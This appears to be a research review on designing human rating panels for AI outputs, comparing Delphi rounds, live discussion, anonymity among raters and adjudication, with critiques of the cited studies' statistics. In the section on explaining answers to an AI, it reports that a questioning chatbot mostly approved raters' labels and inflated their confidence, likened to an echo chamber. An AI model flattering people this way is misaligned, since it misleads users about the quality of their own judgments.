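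Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for "discerning" workers, who could judge an argument on its merits. Questions from a law school admission test did not identify them reliably, but a readability formula worked better. The researchers kept workers whose explanations scored above the median for complexity on at least four of five training questions. These workers were no more accurate than others at first, at 63%, but reached 78% after reading counterarguments.

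The paper also reports this gain as a rise from 58% to 78%, but the 58% comes from different workers, who never wrote or read arguments. The selected workers gained 15 points. The researchers chose them after the experiment, using the same data that showed the benefit, so a new group might gain less. The budget covered only the three tasks, not the cost of finding discerning workers.

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, later had less success with the filter. In their pilot experiments on the same kind of question, it had a limited effect and excluded many workers. They trained workers to judge arguments instead. Workers chose the best justification from a list and then read why their choice was right or wrong. Bad options, for example, cited the wrong rule or drew conclusions that the sentence did not support. Training like this seems safer for expert panels than a readability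 score, which could easily exclude a good pharmacist who writes short notes.

Persuasive writing also carries a risk. In another of the MicroTalk experiments, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading a fellow worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers, but the share of changes that led to the correct answer did not differ significantly. Final accuracy was 71% with the workers' arguments and 80% with the researchers', a difference that could be due to chance. A facilitator who polishes panelists' notes, or has an AI rewrite them, might therefore make the mistaken notes more convincing as well as the correct ones.

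How people receive the arguments may also matter. MicroTalk also tested showing workers an argument for each side before they answered, but this did not make them more likely to be right. The version that worked asked workers to answer first and then showed them one argument against their answer.

### Seeing a split without the reasons

Unlike MicroTalk, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) included a group that learned of a disagreement without reading an argument. Workers in the 2018 study labelled sentences like those in MicroTalk and also decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic.

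In the main arm, 316 workers first labelled ten items alone. The system then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed the item in a text chat under made-up names, in two sessions an hour apart, and then each gave a final answer privately. They could choose either label or mark the item as irresolvable. In one smaller arm, 26 workers saw how their group had split and could answer again without discussion. In the other, 24 workers could answer again without any information about the group.

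Workers who discussed the items had significantly higher F1 scores than workers in either of the smaller arms or workers giving their first answers. Seeing the split made no detectable difference.

The arms of 26 and 24 workers were too small to rule out a modest benefit from seeing the split. Only 25 items had reference labels, all from the sentence task. The scoring also left out final answers of "irresolvable", so workers who gave up on an item they would have got wrong did not lower the score. The researchers scored individuals, so the result does not show how much a group's combined label would have improved.

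Discussion did not settle every disagreement. Schaekermann and colleagues counted an item as resolved only if everyone left in the group chose the same label. Groups were less likely to resolve an item when members blamed the disagreement on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Panels that judge AI outputs would probably face the same obstacles in further rounds.

Groups in which one member wrote most of the words were more likely to reach agreement and to agree on the correct label. This surprised the researchers, who had expected balanced discussion to help. Perhaps one person often had the decisive point and the others only had to read it, as with the fifth rater in the treatment-plan case. Long, even exchanges may also happen mostly on the hardest items. When members thought an item needed expertise, the agreed label was less likely to be correct. For example,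 a group without a pharmacist can agree about a dose even though no one in the group knows the limit.

The researchers also checked whether lone dissenters simply gave in. Groups that started split two to one were about as likely to adopt the majority's label as not, which the researchers took as evidence against groupthink. But the groups that didn't adopt it include both those that adopted the dissenter's label and those that stayed divided, so the result doesn't show how often dissenters persuaded anyone.

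### Written notes or live conversation

Readers of a written note may have questions that it doesn't answer. If the fifth rater writes only "dose too high", a colleague may want to know which limit the rater means. Cicero, the system by Chen and colleagues, pairs two workers who disagree and lets them argue in a live chat for as long as they find it useful.

On 23 questions, mostly from the MicroTalk set, 38 workers who discussed their answers became 16.7 percentage points more accurate. Another 12 workers used a reconstruction of MicroTalk and gained 6.8 points. Both groups had passed the same test of the rules and were similarly accurate before any exchange.

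In the chats, people often replied to a specific point or asked why their partner had chosen an answer, which a prepared note does not allow. The researchers attributed 79% of the changed answers on these questions to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules.

The extra accuracy took much more time. An average discussion took a worker 225 seconds, partly because people had to wait for replies, while reading a counterargument and answering again took 14 seconds. Each worker had about 8 discussions in Cicero or read about 17 counterarguments in the reconstruction. Discussions therefore took each worker roughly 29 minutes for a gain of 16.7 points, while counterarguments took 4 minutes, excluding the time needed to write them, for a gain of 6.8. These gains are for individuals, but Chen (2023) reports in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* that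 Cicero also remained more accurate than MicroTalk after expectation-maximisation combined each system's answers. Chen calls the live version expensive.

Cicero's most striking result came from a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Workers had to find the word that was related to one of several clues but not to any of the forbidden ones. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, but only 12 workers took part, and no comparison group tried the puzzles without discussion. Workers could discuss the same puzzle with several partners in turn, so a good explanation could spread. Each puzzle also had one best answer by design, which is easy to recognise once somebody explains it. A wrong dose is a little like such an answer, because anyone with the right table can confirm it, but whether a long report is well argued can't be confirmed so easily.

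Older research on forecasting panels gives less reason to prefer conversation. The nominal group technique, in which members talk first, differs from Delphi partly because reasons are spoken rather than written. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which the talking groups were more accurate, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. They suggest that talk may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members. Cicero partly avoided this problem by having people discuss in pairs, in writing.

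For most rating work, a sensible compromise seems to be having panelists exchange written notes and letting them post questions about a note before the final vote. This would allow some back-and-forth without making anyone wait online for a partner. None of these experiments tested this design, though Chen and colleagues expected a version without live chat to cost much less.

### Explaining an answer to an AI

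If much of the benefit comes from having to explain an answer, a rater may not need a human partner. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tested a chatbot that questions raters about their reasoning. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, and instructed it to ask for evidence, point out gaps and avoid outside facts. Each of 133 people labelled one sentence and one product review, discussed both labels with the chatbot, and could then change them.

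On sentences with reference labels, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 64.79%. The researchers compared this with 2018 data from Schaekermann and colleagues, in which accuracy rose only from 47.16% to 48.86%. At first sight, accuracy improved much more when the partner was a chatbot than when the partners were other people.

The comparison is weak because the new participants came from a different recruitment platform, earned more per hour, labelled two items instead of ten and were more accurate before any discussion. The 2018 figures also understate the effect of discussion because they include labels on which the group disagreed too little to trigger one. The new result rests on only 71 labels, so the rise is eight more correct labels, and the margin of error around 64.79% is about 11 points in each direction. A fair test would randomly assign people to discussion with the chatbot, discussion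 with a human partner or reconsidering their labels alone.

The chatbot also sometimes insisted that a sentence must state the relationship outright, although the rules allowed some inferences. Most of the participants' initial errors were "yes" answers that should have been "no", so an overly strict chatbot could have improved their scores for the wrong reason.

Participants also became more confident. Across both tasks, they were very sure of 58% of their labels before the conversation and 85% afterwards. The chatbot most often responded by approving the participant's label, and one participant compared it to an echo chamber. Raters who have just received approval may be harder to persuade when a colleague finds a real error, so a panel should collect confidence ratings before any such conversation.

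Discussion is also slow. Labelling and discussing two items took 15 minutes on average, or nearly 8 minutes an item. MicroTalk workers who only answered questions could have produced about ten independent labels in that time.

Most importantly, this kind of chatbot does not pass information between raters. It can prompt the first four raters to say what they checked, and one of them might then look up the dose, but it has no access to what the fifth rater found. So although it can improve first-round answers, a panel would still need to exchange notes afterwards.

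### Showing the scores alongside the reasons

A panel that collects reasons must still decide whether to show the vote count with them. Rowe and Wright recommend giving panelists the average together with everyone's reasons, but in their 1996 experiment, the panelists who improved most saw reasons without averages. The labelling experiments don't settle the matter, because neither compared the same reasons with and without a count. Workers in MicroTalk were told only that somebody disagreed, while the chat in the study by Schaekermann and colleagues displayed the votes.

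Withholding the count until after the final vote seems safer for a panel that may contain a lone correct rater. The fifth rater would have less reason to give way, and the other four would have to judge the note on its content. The count is more useful to the organisers, who need it to decide which items to send to a second round.

Asking everyone for a reason, as Rowe and Wright suggest, would also protect the fifth rater better than asking only the outliers. The four raters who accepted the plan may write that it follows the usual steps or reads sensibly, and the fifth rater can then see that none of them mentions checking the dose.

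## Anonymity among raters

Raters may react differently to an objection when they know who made it. Suppose the fifth rater on the treatment plan is a trainee, and one of the four who accepted it heads a hospital department. In a meeting, the trainee might say nothing about the dose, or the others might dismiss the objection. On an anonymous panel, the department head would have to judge the note without knowing that a trainee wrote it. A rating platform can easily hide names, but doing so also hides who has relevant expertise and makes raters less accountable to one another.

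### Kinds of anonymity

"Anonymous" can refer to several arrangements, and the Delphi method requires only one of them.

| Who lacks the information | What they don't know | Main purpose | Required by Delphi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other raters | Who gave which answer | Keeps status from affecting how raters judge an argument | Yes |
| The organiser | Who gave which answer | Lets raters give answers the organiser may dislike | No |
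| The public | Who the raters were | Protects raters from outside pressure | No |
| The raters | Which model wrote the output | Keeps opinions about a company or model out of the ratings | No |

Panelists can know who else is on a Delphi panel, as long as they can't match answers to people. On a small panel of specialists, they may still guess who wrote an answer, since a note about kidney dosing probably comes from the pharmacist. The facilitator usually knows who gave which answer, because in the classical procedure someone has to ask the people with outlying answers for their reasons. A facilitator who didn't want to know would need to use codes in place of names.

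Hiding the model's name resembles double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities (*What is open peer review?*). In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled trials that hid authors' names from reviewers at medical journals. They found no clear effect on review quality or on how often reviewers recommended rejection, but the estimates were imprecise. They also point out that the purpose of hiding authors' names is fairness, which neither outcome measures. Removing a model's name takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing even if some raters recognise the model by its style.

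A panel also has to decide whether to link each rater's comments. Under a stable pseudonym such as "Rater 3", readers can follow one person's argument through the rounds and see when two objections come from the same person. But Rater 3 can also earn a reputation by making a few good catches, and the others may start to defer to it. Such a reputation is probably a better guide than a job title, but deference would still make the raters' answers less independent. Unlinked comments prevent this but make the discussion more confusing. Delphi allows both. For a panel that rates many outputs, giving each rater a new pseudonym for each output seems a reasonable compromise.

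### The argument for hiding names

The case for hiding raters' names from one another depends on three claims: status and majorities sway people's judgments, neither is a good guide to who is right, and hiding names weakens the influence of both.

The argument is stronger for status than for majorities, because a majority is often right. In the earlier example of five equally accurate raters, someone outvoted four to one had a 93% chance of being wrong. Hiding names also doesn't hide the vote count, so an anonymous dissenter can still see that everyone else disagrees.

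Anonymity may remove the fear of dissenting in public, which is one part of majority pressure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people sat with actors who unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer to a simple question. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues note in *Social Influence among Experts* that some subjects later said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results or angering the group. An anonymous rater has less reason to worry about angering anyone. But a rater who gives way because four colleagues are probably right would do so even anonymously.

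### Delphi panels and open meetings

RAND compared questionnaires with discussion in two experiments in 1968. In the more direct one, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered 20 almanac questions. Each group answered ten by discussion and ten by questionnaire. For the discussions, Dalkey and his colleagues had the group list everything it knew, work out several ways to estimate the answer, compare them and try to agree. For the questionnaires, the students sat in separate cubicles and gave four rounds of estimates, seeing the group's medians and quartiles between rounds. The group using the questionnaire was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the group using discussion was closer on 7. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

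The other experiment added discussion to Delphi. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone and then revised their answers after seeing the group's median and quartiles. The median improved on eight questions and worsened on four. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered privately again, and the median improved on nine questions and worsened on eight. Discussion therefore worsened the median about as often as it improved it, although the experimenters had warned the groups about the usual biases of discussion.

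Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups using any method they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then asked all the groups to discuss a few of the indices face to face and agree on an answer. The two Delphi groups got worse on seven of nine forecasts, while the other two groups improved on six of nine. The Delphi groups may have already exchanged what they knew and had little left to gain from talking, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

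The wider literature also favours Delphi. Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary interacting groups, one in which they were less accurate, and one tie, though the abstract of their 1999 review gives two ties. This record is better than that of most group techniques, but it covers few studies and does not measure how large the gains were.

The evidence does not show that anonymity gives Delphi panels their advantage over meetings. A Delphi panel also differs from a meeting in its written format, private first judgments, filtered feedback and averaged result, and any of these could explain the advantage.

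Nominal groups help separate the possibilities, because their members know who made each argument but the result is still an average of private judgments. If hiding the source of arguments were very important, Delphi should usually beat nominal groups. As described earlier, it did so in only one of six comparisons, while nominal groups won two. This suggests that much of Delphi's advantage over meetings comes from private final votes and averaging, which a panel can use without hiding anyone's name. The evidence is indirect, since nominal groups also get any benefits of live conversation.

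A study of grant reviewers supports the same suspicion. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* describes how Fogelholm and colleagues had two separate panels evaluate the same 65 medical proposals in Finland. On each panel, two reviewers scored a proposal independently, and then the panel discussed it and agreed on a score. Agreement between the two panels' final scores was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.23. Averaging each panel's two independent scores instead gave the same kappa.

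The averages differed by two points or more on 14% of proposals, compared with 26% for the agreed scores. Boudreau takes this as support for averaging, but averages tend to lie nearer the middle of the scale, so large gaps between them are rarer anyway. The safer conclusion is that the meetings did not make the results more reliable. Even that is a good reason for a project that rates AI outputs not to pay for meetings.

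### A trial that hid only the names

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test from scientific peer review, run at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Each paper usually had three or four reviewers, who assessed it independently and then discussed it on a typed forum, where they could change their scores. The researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two conditions, which differed only in whether reviewers could see the names of the others on the same paper. After withdrawals, the trial covered 632 papers, with 289 reviewers in each condition.

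To measure the influence of seniority, the researchers examined the 484 papers that had both senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers) and junior reviewers (students and postdocs). For each accepted paper, they looked at who had given the highest score before the discussion, and for each rejected paper, who had given the lowest.

| | Names hidden | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to senior reviewers only | 40% | 50% |
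| Decision closest to junior reviewers only | 29% | 25% |
| Posts per paper by each senior reviewer | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Posts per paper by each junior reviewer | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average politeness of posts (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.71 |
| Felt comfortable expressing an opinion (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.10 |

Decisions followed senior reviewers more closely when names were visible. When names were hidden, decisions still followed senior reviewers more than other reviewers, but senior reviewers wrote about 60% of the reviews, which could explain most of that gap. This is the best direct evidence that hiding names weakens the influence of status, but it is not overwhelming. The p-value was 0.04, and the researchers tested several other outcomes, which makes one such result by chance more likely. The condition with visible names also had slightly more senior reviewers, which could account for a small part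 of the difference between conditions.

The meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions much as a journal's associate editors do, could see the reviewers' names in both conditions, so they could have favoured senior reviewers in either. The difference therefore probably arose from how the reviewers treated one another.

The trial did not measure whether the decisions were correct. Rastogi and colleagues call the extra influence of senior reviewers "undue", but if senior reviewers were better judges, hiding their names would have made the decisions worse. The same problem would arise on a panel that judges treatment plans. A pharmacist's objection to a dose deserves more weight than the same words from someone who has never prescribed the drug, but readers can't give it that weight if the note is unsigned.

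Junior reviewers in this study posted about equally often whether names were visible or hidden, although a common argument for anonymity is that junior people stay silent when others can see who they are. Overall posting rose when names were hidden, but the rise fell just short of statistical significance, and senior reviewers accounted for nearly all of it. Reviewers whose names were visible reported feeling slightly more comfortable, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than a quarter of reviewers answered the survey.

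### Influence that remains without names

Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how much seeing other scores, without any comments, can change anonymous experts' own scores. They recruited 277 medical school faculty to judge 47 research proposals online. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. After giving an overall score from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw an invented range of scores, attributed to other reviewers, that was entirely above or below their own score. A control group saw only their own scores again.

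Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of the cases where they saw invented scores, usually by one point. Nobody in the control group changed a score. So a visible majority influences experts even when they are anonymous to each other.

The reviewers had no way to know that the scores were invented, and it is usually sensible to move towards the scores of several independent colleagues. The experiment measured how readily experts yield to others' scores. Because the invented scores were unrelated to the proposals, it could not show whether real scores would have made the ratings more accurate.

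Status also affected how often reviewers changed their scores, with the most highly cited tenth doing so about 24 percentage points less often than the others. An anonymous panel can hide a department head's rank from the other raters, but the department head still knows it. As an earlier section showed, a group's average moves towards the people who change their scores least, so confident senior raters can end up with extra weight even when nobody knows who they are.

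That would be an advantage if they were also more accurate, but Teplitskiy and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between how highly cited reviewers were and how far their scores lay from the other reviewers' average. Distance from the average is a weak measure of quality, since a reviewer who alone notices a fatal flaw would do badly on it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a high-status rater who refuses to change a score is probably right.

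*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined these data with a similar experiment in another grant competition, for 761 reviews in total. Boudreau reports that reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.75 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43. Lane and colleagues concluded that negative information has more influence and could put novel projects at a disadvantage. Boudreau objects that people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move up. Among reviews that started at 4, 5 or 6, the shifts were nearly equal, at 0.62 down and 0.56 up.

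Boudreau also calls the convergence nearly universal, which seems too strong. Only two reviews moved away from the invented scores, but in the first experiment more than half did not move at all.

Reviewers who saw lower scores wrote longer comments about a proposal's weaknesses, which is more worrying for rating work. They may have looked harder and found real problems, but Boudreau suggests they may instead have been justifying a change they had already decided to make. A panel can reduce this risk by collecting everyone's reasons before it shows any scores.

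Whoever speaks first may also influence the other raters. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, investigated this at a large machine learning conference. They wanted to explain an earlier result about reviewers of medical care, in which discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other but not with other pairs. This would happen if each pair simply followed its first speaker.

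The researchers chose 1,544 papers, aiming for borderline ones on which reviewers disagreed. For about half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. Reviewers followed the requests reasonably well. On a scale of 1 to 6, opening reviewers had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. But papers in the first group did no better. The conference accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of the second group, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups, scores moved towards the average of the reviewers' initial scores.

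Earlier laboratory studies had found that the first proposal in a discussion predicts the outcome well, but in some of them the first speakers had chosen to speak first and may have been more forceful people. The conference reviewers had also written full reviews before anyone spoke, which may have protected them from the first speaker's influence. If so, a private first judgment would provide some of the protection that people attribute to anonymity. This is only a plausible explanation, because the trial did not vary either feature. The trial also did not measure whether the accepted papers were the better ones.

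### The case for named raters

People may work harder when their names are on the result. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes this argument for ratings of AI answers on politics and breaking news. The company uses no anonymous raters and argues that experts who spent decades building a public reputation will protect it, which makes them harder to pressure and less likely to compromise. This is plausible, but Forum AI sells such evaluations and gives no data comparing named experts with anonymous ones.

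Bruce and colleagues pooled trials in which medical journals told some peer reviewers that authors or fellow reviewers would see their names. These reviewers wrote slightly better reports, and their average report would score higher than about 56% of anonymous ones. The time they spent did not clearly differ. The rating scales cover qualities such as how constructive and well supported the comments are, so they do not show whether the reviewer reached the right verdict.

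Named reviewers were also less willing to recommend rejection. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, the pooled estimate implies that named ones would recommend rejecting about 36%, although results varied considerably between trials. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* reports that at one journal, signed reviews were better and more courteous, but took longer to write and were more favourable. Leniency could be a serious problem in AI rating if a developer can see who criticised its model and decides whom to hire for the next project.

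Raters may also have reason to fear their colleagues. *The limitations to our understanding of peer review* describes the concern that junior researchers who offend senior ones could later lose grants or collaborations. A trainee on a panel who contradicts a department head faces much the same risk.

Anonymity among raters can prevent some kinds of dishonesty and make others easier. In the survey by Rastogi and colleagues, 12 of 167 people said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's names, nearly all at other venues. In some cases, a reviewer had apparently given the names to authors, who then pressed for a good review. Hiding names makes this harder. But one respondent warned that a dishonest reviewer can manipulate the discussion more easily when nobody knows who is speaking. On a rating platform, one person with two accounts could look like two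 raters who agree.

### Names known only to the organiser

Many of these conflicts disappear if raters are anonymous to one another but not to the organiser. The organiser can then check qualifications, test each rater on items with known answers, and look for accounts that agree suspiciously often. The organiser can also hold raters accountable by withholding future assignments from those who do careless work.

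Rastogi and colleagues tested this arrangement by hiding reviewers' names from each other while the meta-reviewers and conference chairs still knew who everyone was. That may be why posts did not become less polite. The politeness scores came from a small language model whose repeated ratings of the same post correlated at only 0.42, so even after averaging they could have missed a subtle change. But the result gives some reassurance that hiding names within a supervised panel does not lead to open rudeness.

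An organiser can also publish a list of the panel's members without saying who gave which answer. Experts would then have some reason to protect the panel's reputation, though no single person would have to answer for a bad rating. Some respondents to the conference survey suggested also revealing names to the other reviewers once the discussion had ended. This would let people take credit for good work, but expecting it would affect what raters wrote, because a trainee who contradicted the department head would know that the head would later find out.

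Knowing the names could also bias the organiser, who might put the department head's note first or summarise it with more care. To prevent this, one person or program can keep the list of identities while another prepares the feedback from unsigned notes.

Raters can also break anonymity themselves. Rastogi and colleagues heard of well-known researchers who revealed their identities in anonymous discussions to sway the other participants. A facilitator should therefore remove phrases such as "as head of cardiology" and ask for evidence that others can check. If the pharmacist's note cites the official dosing table, the other raters can look up the limit without knowing who wrote the note.

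## Evidence from panels judging AI outputs and comparable expert cases

Researchers who evaluate AI systems often let raters share their judgments, but rarely as a Delphi panel would. Usually the raters judge an item alone and then meet, or a senior colleague settles their disagreements. Most of these studies measure agreement but not accuracy. The closest tests of accuracy come from outside AI, in studies of eye specialists who grade photographs and panels that predict whether research findings will replicate.

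### A consensus meeting called Delphi

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 six-level scales to measure how demanding test questions are for AI systems. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and fields such as social science. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated the questions, and five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases, 50 for each scale, to check the model's ratings.

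Three people rated each case independently, then held what the paper calls a Delphi consensus meeting. If the highest and lowest ratings were two or more levels apart, they discussed the case until they agreed. Otherwise, the majority's rating stood.

In this procedure, colleagues first judged items privately, then met to discuss the disputed ones, so the review was not anonymous. Nobody gave a private second rating, and they had to agree on one level for each disputed item.

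Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

Before the meeting, agreement among the three people averaged 0.83, the score two raters would get on a six-level scale if they always differed by one level. Agreement ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of social science to 0.91 on several scales. After the meeting, agreement between the panel's ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

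The figure of 0.83 compares people with one another, while 0.86 compares the panel with an AI model, so the rise does not measure the meeting's effect. No second panel repeated the exercise, and the questions had no known correct levels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method helped reduce individual biases and inconsistencies, which is plausible but untested.

The meeting was more informative about why the raters had disagreed. Some had misread a term, mainly those whose main everyday language was not English. Some lacked the knowledge to judge a hard question, and cultural background affected ratings on a few scales. Occasionally, raters could not explain their own ratings afterwards, perhaps because they were tired. They had spent about a minute on each case.

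AI research has used the full Delphi procedure, but not to have human panels judge AI outputs. In *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025), ten experts used anonymous questionnaires with feedback to choose criteria for judging AI-assisted stories, but did not rate the stories. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), AI models play every role, including the facilitator, so the results provide little evidence about human raters.

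Other studies use some of the language of multi-round review but follow different procedures. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adapted its scale from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a relative of Delphi in which panelists normally rate twice with a discussion in between. But its physicians rated without seeing one another's ratings. In *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, the "four rounds" were scoring sessions on four separate days. The "adjudication" in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) was a majority vote of three physicians, with agreement of 0.566 by Fleiss' kappa.

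Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions in 100 medical cases, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. The researchers could then score any AI system by the actions it recommended or left out. This makes each human judgment smaller and easier, and lets researchers reuse the ratings for new systems, but it only works if someone can list the relevant actions in advance.

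### Settling disputed items

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested whether AI advice serves the user's actual goal. Two of its authors scored all 4,134 replies. When their scores differed by two points or more on any dimension, they reread the notes on what a good reply had to contain, shared their scores and written reasons, and jointly chose a final score. Cohen's kappa was at least 0.70 on all three dimensions.

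In a group of two, each rater knows who gave the other score, so anonymity is impossible. There is also no majority to defer to, and the more stubborn person may prevail. The researchers could have checked for this by recording whose score the pair adopted after each discussion.

AI-written mathematical proofs are more like long arguments, since one bad step can invalidate pages of good work. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the proofs on a scale from 0 to 7 and discussed any gap of more than one point. They could consult an AI-generated judgment before grading. If both did, they may have repeated the same AI mistake, and their similar grades would not have led to a discussion that could expose it.

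*QEDBench* (2026) gave university-level proofs to 48 evaluators with advanced training in mathematics or theoretical computer science. They graded only problems from the areas in which they had published. Where possible, two evaluators graded each problem, and a third expert settled disagreements. Each grader provided a score, a written justification and a copy of the proof with the errors marked. This was all the material needed for feedback that includes graders' reasons, so sending the marked copies back to the graders for a private second score would have added only the time to reread them.

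Anonymous multi-round review could help because mathematicians often agree that a proof has failed without agreeing why. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded answers to 18 research-level questions. They gave the same overall score, from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained faulty logic. Some were grading outside their speciality, so the usual graders might do better.

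Raters' own doubts may not reliably show which proofs need another review. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked proofs as correct or incorrect and could flag a judgment as uncertain, but they flagged fewer than 3%. The problems were different and probably easier, but such a low rate suggests that a project should send items to a second round when raters disagree, even if each rater feels sure.

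A long document may also need more than one kind of expert. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether AI helped teams of people write more workable attack plans. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans. The researchers combined scores for biological and operational feasibility with a geometric mean, so a plan with a 9 and a 1 scored 3, while an ordinary average would have given it 5. This rule suits any argument that a single flaw can ruin.

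In medicine, adjudication can produce cleaner labels by removing difficult cases. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about cancer patients' records to provide reference labels for an AI system. They agreed directly on 326 of 500 answers. Adjudication settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31, nearly all because both experts had abstained. Direct agreement fell from 83% at the first of three question levels to 61% at the third. Excluding questions that nobody can answer is reasonable, but readers should know how many hard cases were removed.

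The threshold for a dispute matters too. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of AI tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, counted clinicians' scores as substantially different only if they were at least three points apart on a six-point scale. In one set of ratings, this happened 3.7% of the time. That figure is an average across 13 qualities, including fluency and brevity, which had no substantial differences. The rate was 7.5% for the safety of the advice and 12.5% for prudence.

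No threshold helps when both raters miss the same error. If each rater again has a one-in-five chance of noticing the wrong dose in the treatment plan, both will miss it 64% of the time, both will catch it 4% of the time, and they will disagree 32% of the time. If an adjudicator reads the objector's note and accepts it 70% of the time, the plan is rejected about 26% of the time overall. If the adjudicator has to find the error without the note, the plan is rejected only about 10% of the time.

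Based on the earlier timings, two raters who write reasons and an adjudicator who spends 10 minutes on each dispute take about 27 minutes per plan. Five single-pass raters take 50 minutes, with a 6% rejection rate, and a panel of five that exchanges notes takes 80 minutes, with a 63% rejection rate. Double grading with an adjudicator who reads the notes is therefore a serious alternative to Delphi that takes less working time, though these figures depend on invented probabilities.

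Few projects check their adjudicated labels by having a sample labelled again. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on a dataset of about 200,000 Bangla social-media comments. Two annotators judged whether each comment was positive, neutral or negative, and a senior validator settled disagreements. In a blind audit of a sample, the new labels matched the final ones 94.2% of the time. The original annotators' kappa of 0.73 implies that they agreed with each other on roughly 83% of comments. The final labels therefore look more repeatable than a single annotator's, unless the auditors were better annotators. The comments were short and written by people, but the same audit would work on AI outputs.

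### Practice rounds before single-pass rating

In some projects, raters practise on a few shared items and discuss their differences before rating the rest alone. This can clear up vague instructions, but raters cannot share what they notice in later items.

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, measured raters before and after such a discussion. The researchers were studying whether AI replies to people seeking counselling encourage reflection or dependence. Seven graduate trainees in clinical fields rated AI replies on 20 attributes, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then independently rated a second set of replies. Three experts who had written the rating scheme agreed on the reference labels.

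| Match with the experts' labels | Before the workshop | After the workshop | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers kept for the main study | 74.2% | 78.8% | +4.6 |
| One reviewer dropped | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |
| All seven | 73.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |

The workshop may have helped, but the two sets contained different items, and the second could have been easier. No group rated both sets without a workshop. The two largest gains, of 7.8 points each, came from reviewers whose first-round scores were among the lowest, and chance variation in that round would also produce this pattern. Part of the published 78.8% comes from dropping the weakest reviewer after seeing the results. This is a sensible way to hire raters, but it means the figure overstates the effect of training alone.

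Trainees' agreement with the experts comes closer to measuring accuracy than agreement among the trainees would. But it still measures how well trainees apply the experts' scheme, and the experts could be wrong about which replies make people dependent.

After the practice rounds, reviewers judged about 4,100 AI replies, mostly with one reviewer per reply. Writing the manual, training reviewers and running workshops had taken 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work. That work can be spread over later items, whereas a second round on every reply would add work for each one.

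Raters can still disagree widely after discussing practice cases together. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three people rate the sound of customer-service calls handled by AI. The raters scored five practice calls alone, discussed their differences with a moderator, and then independently scored 209 recordings on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.15 to 0.08, which is at best barely above chance.

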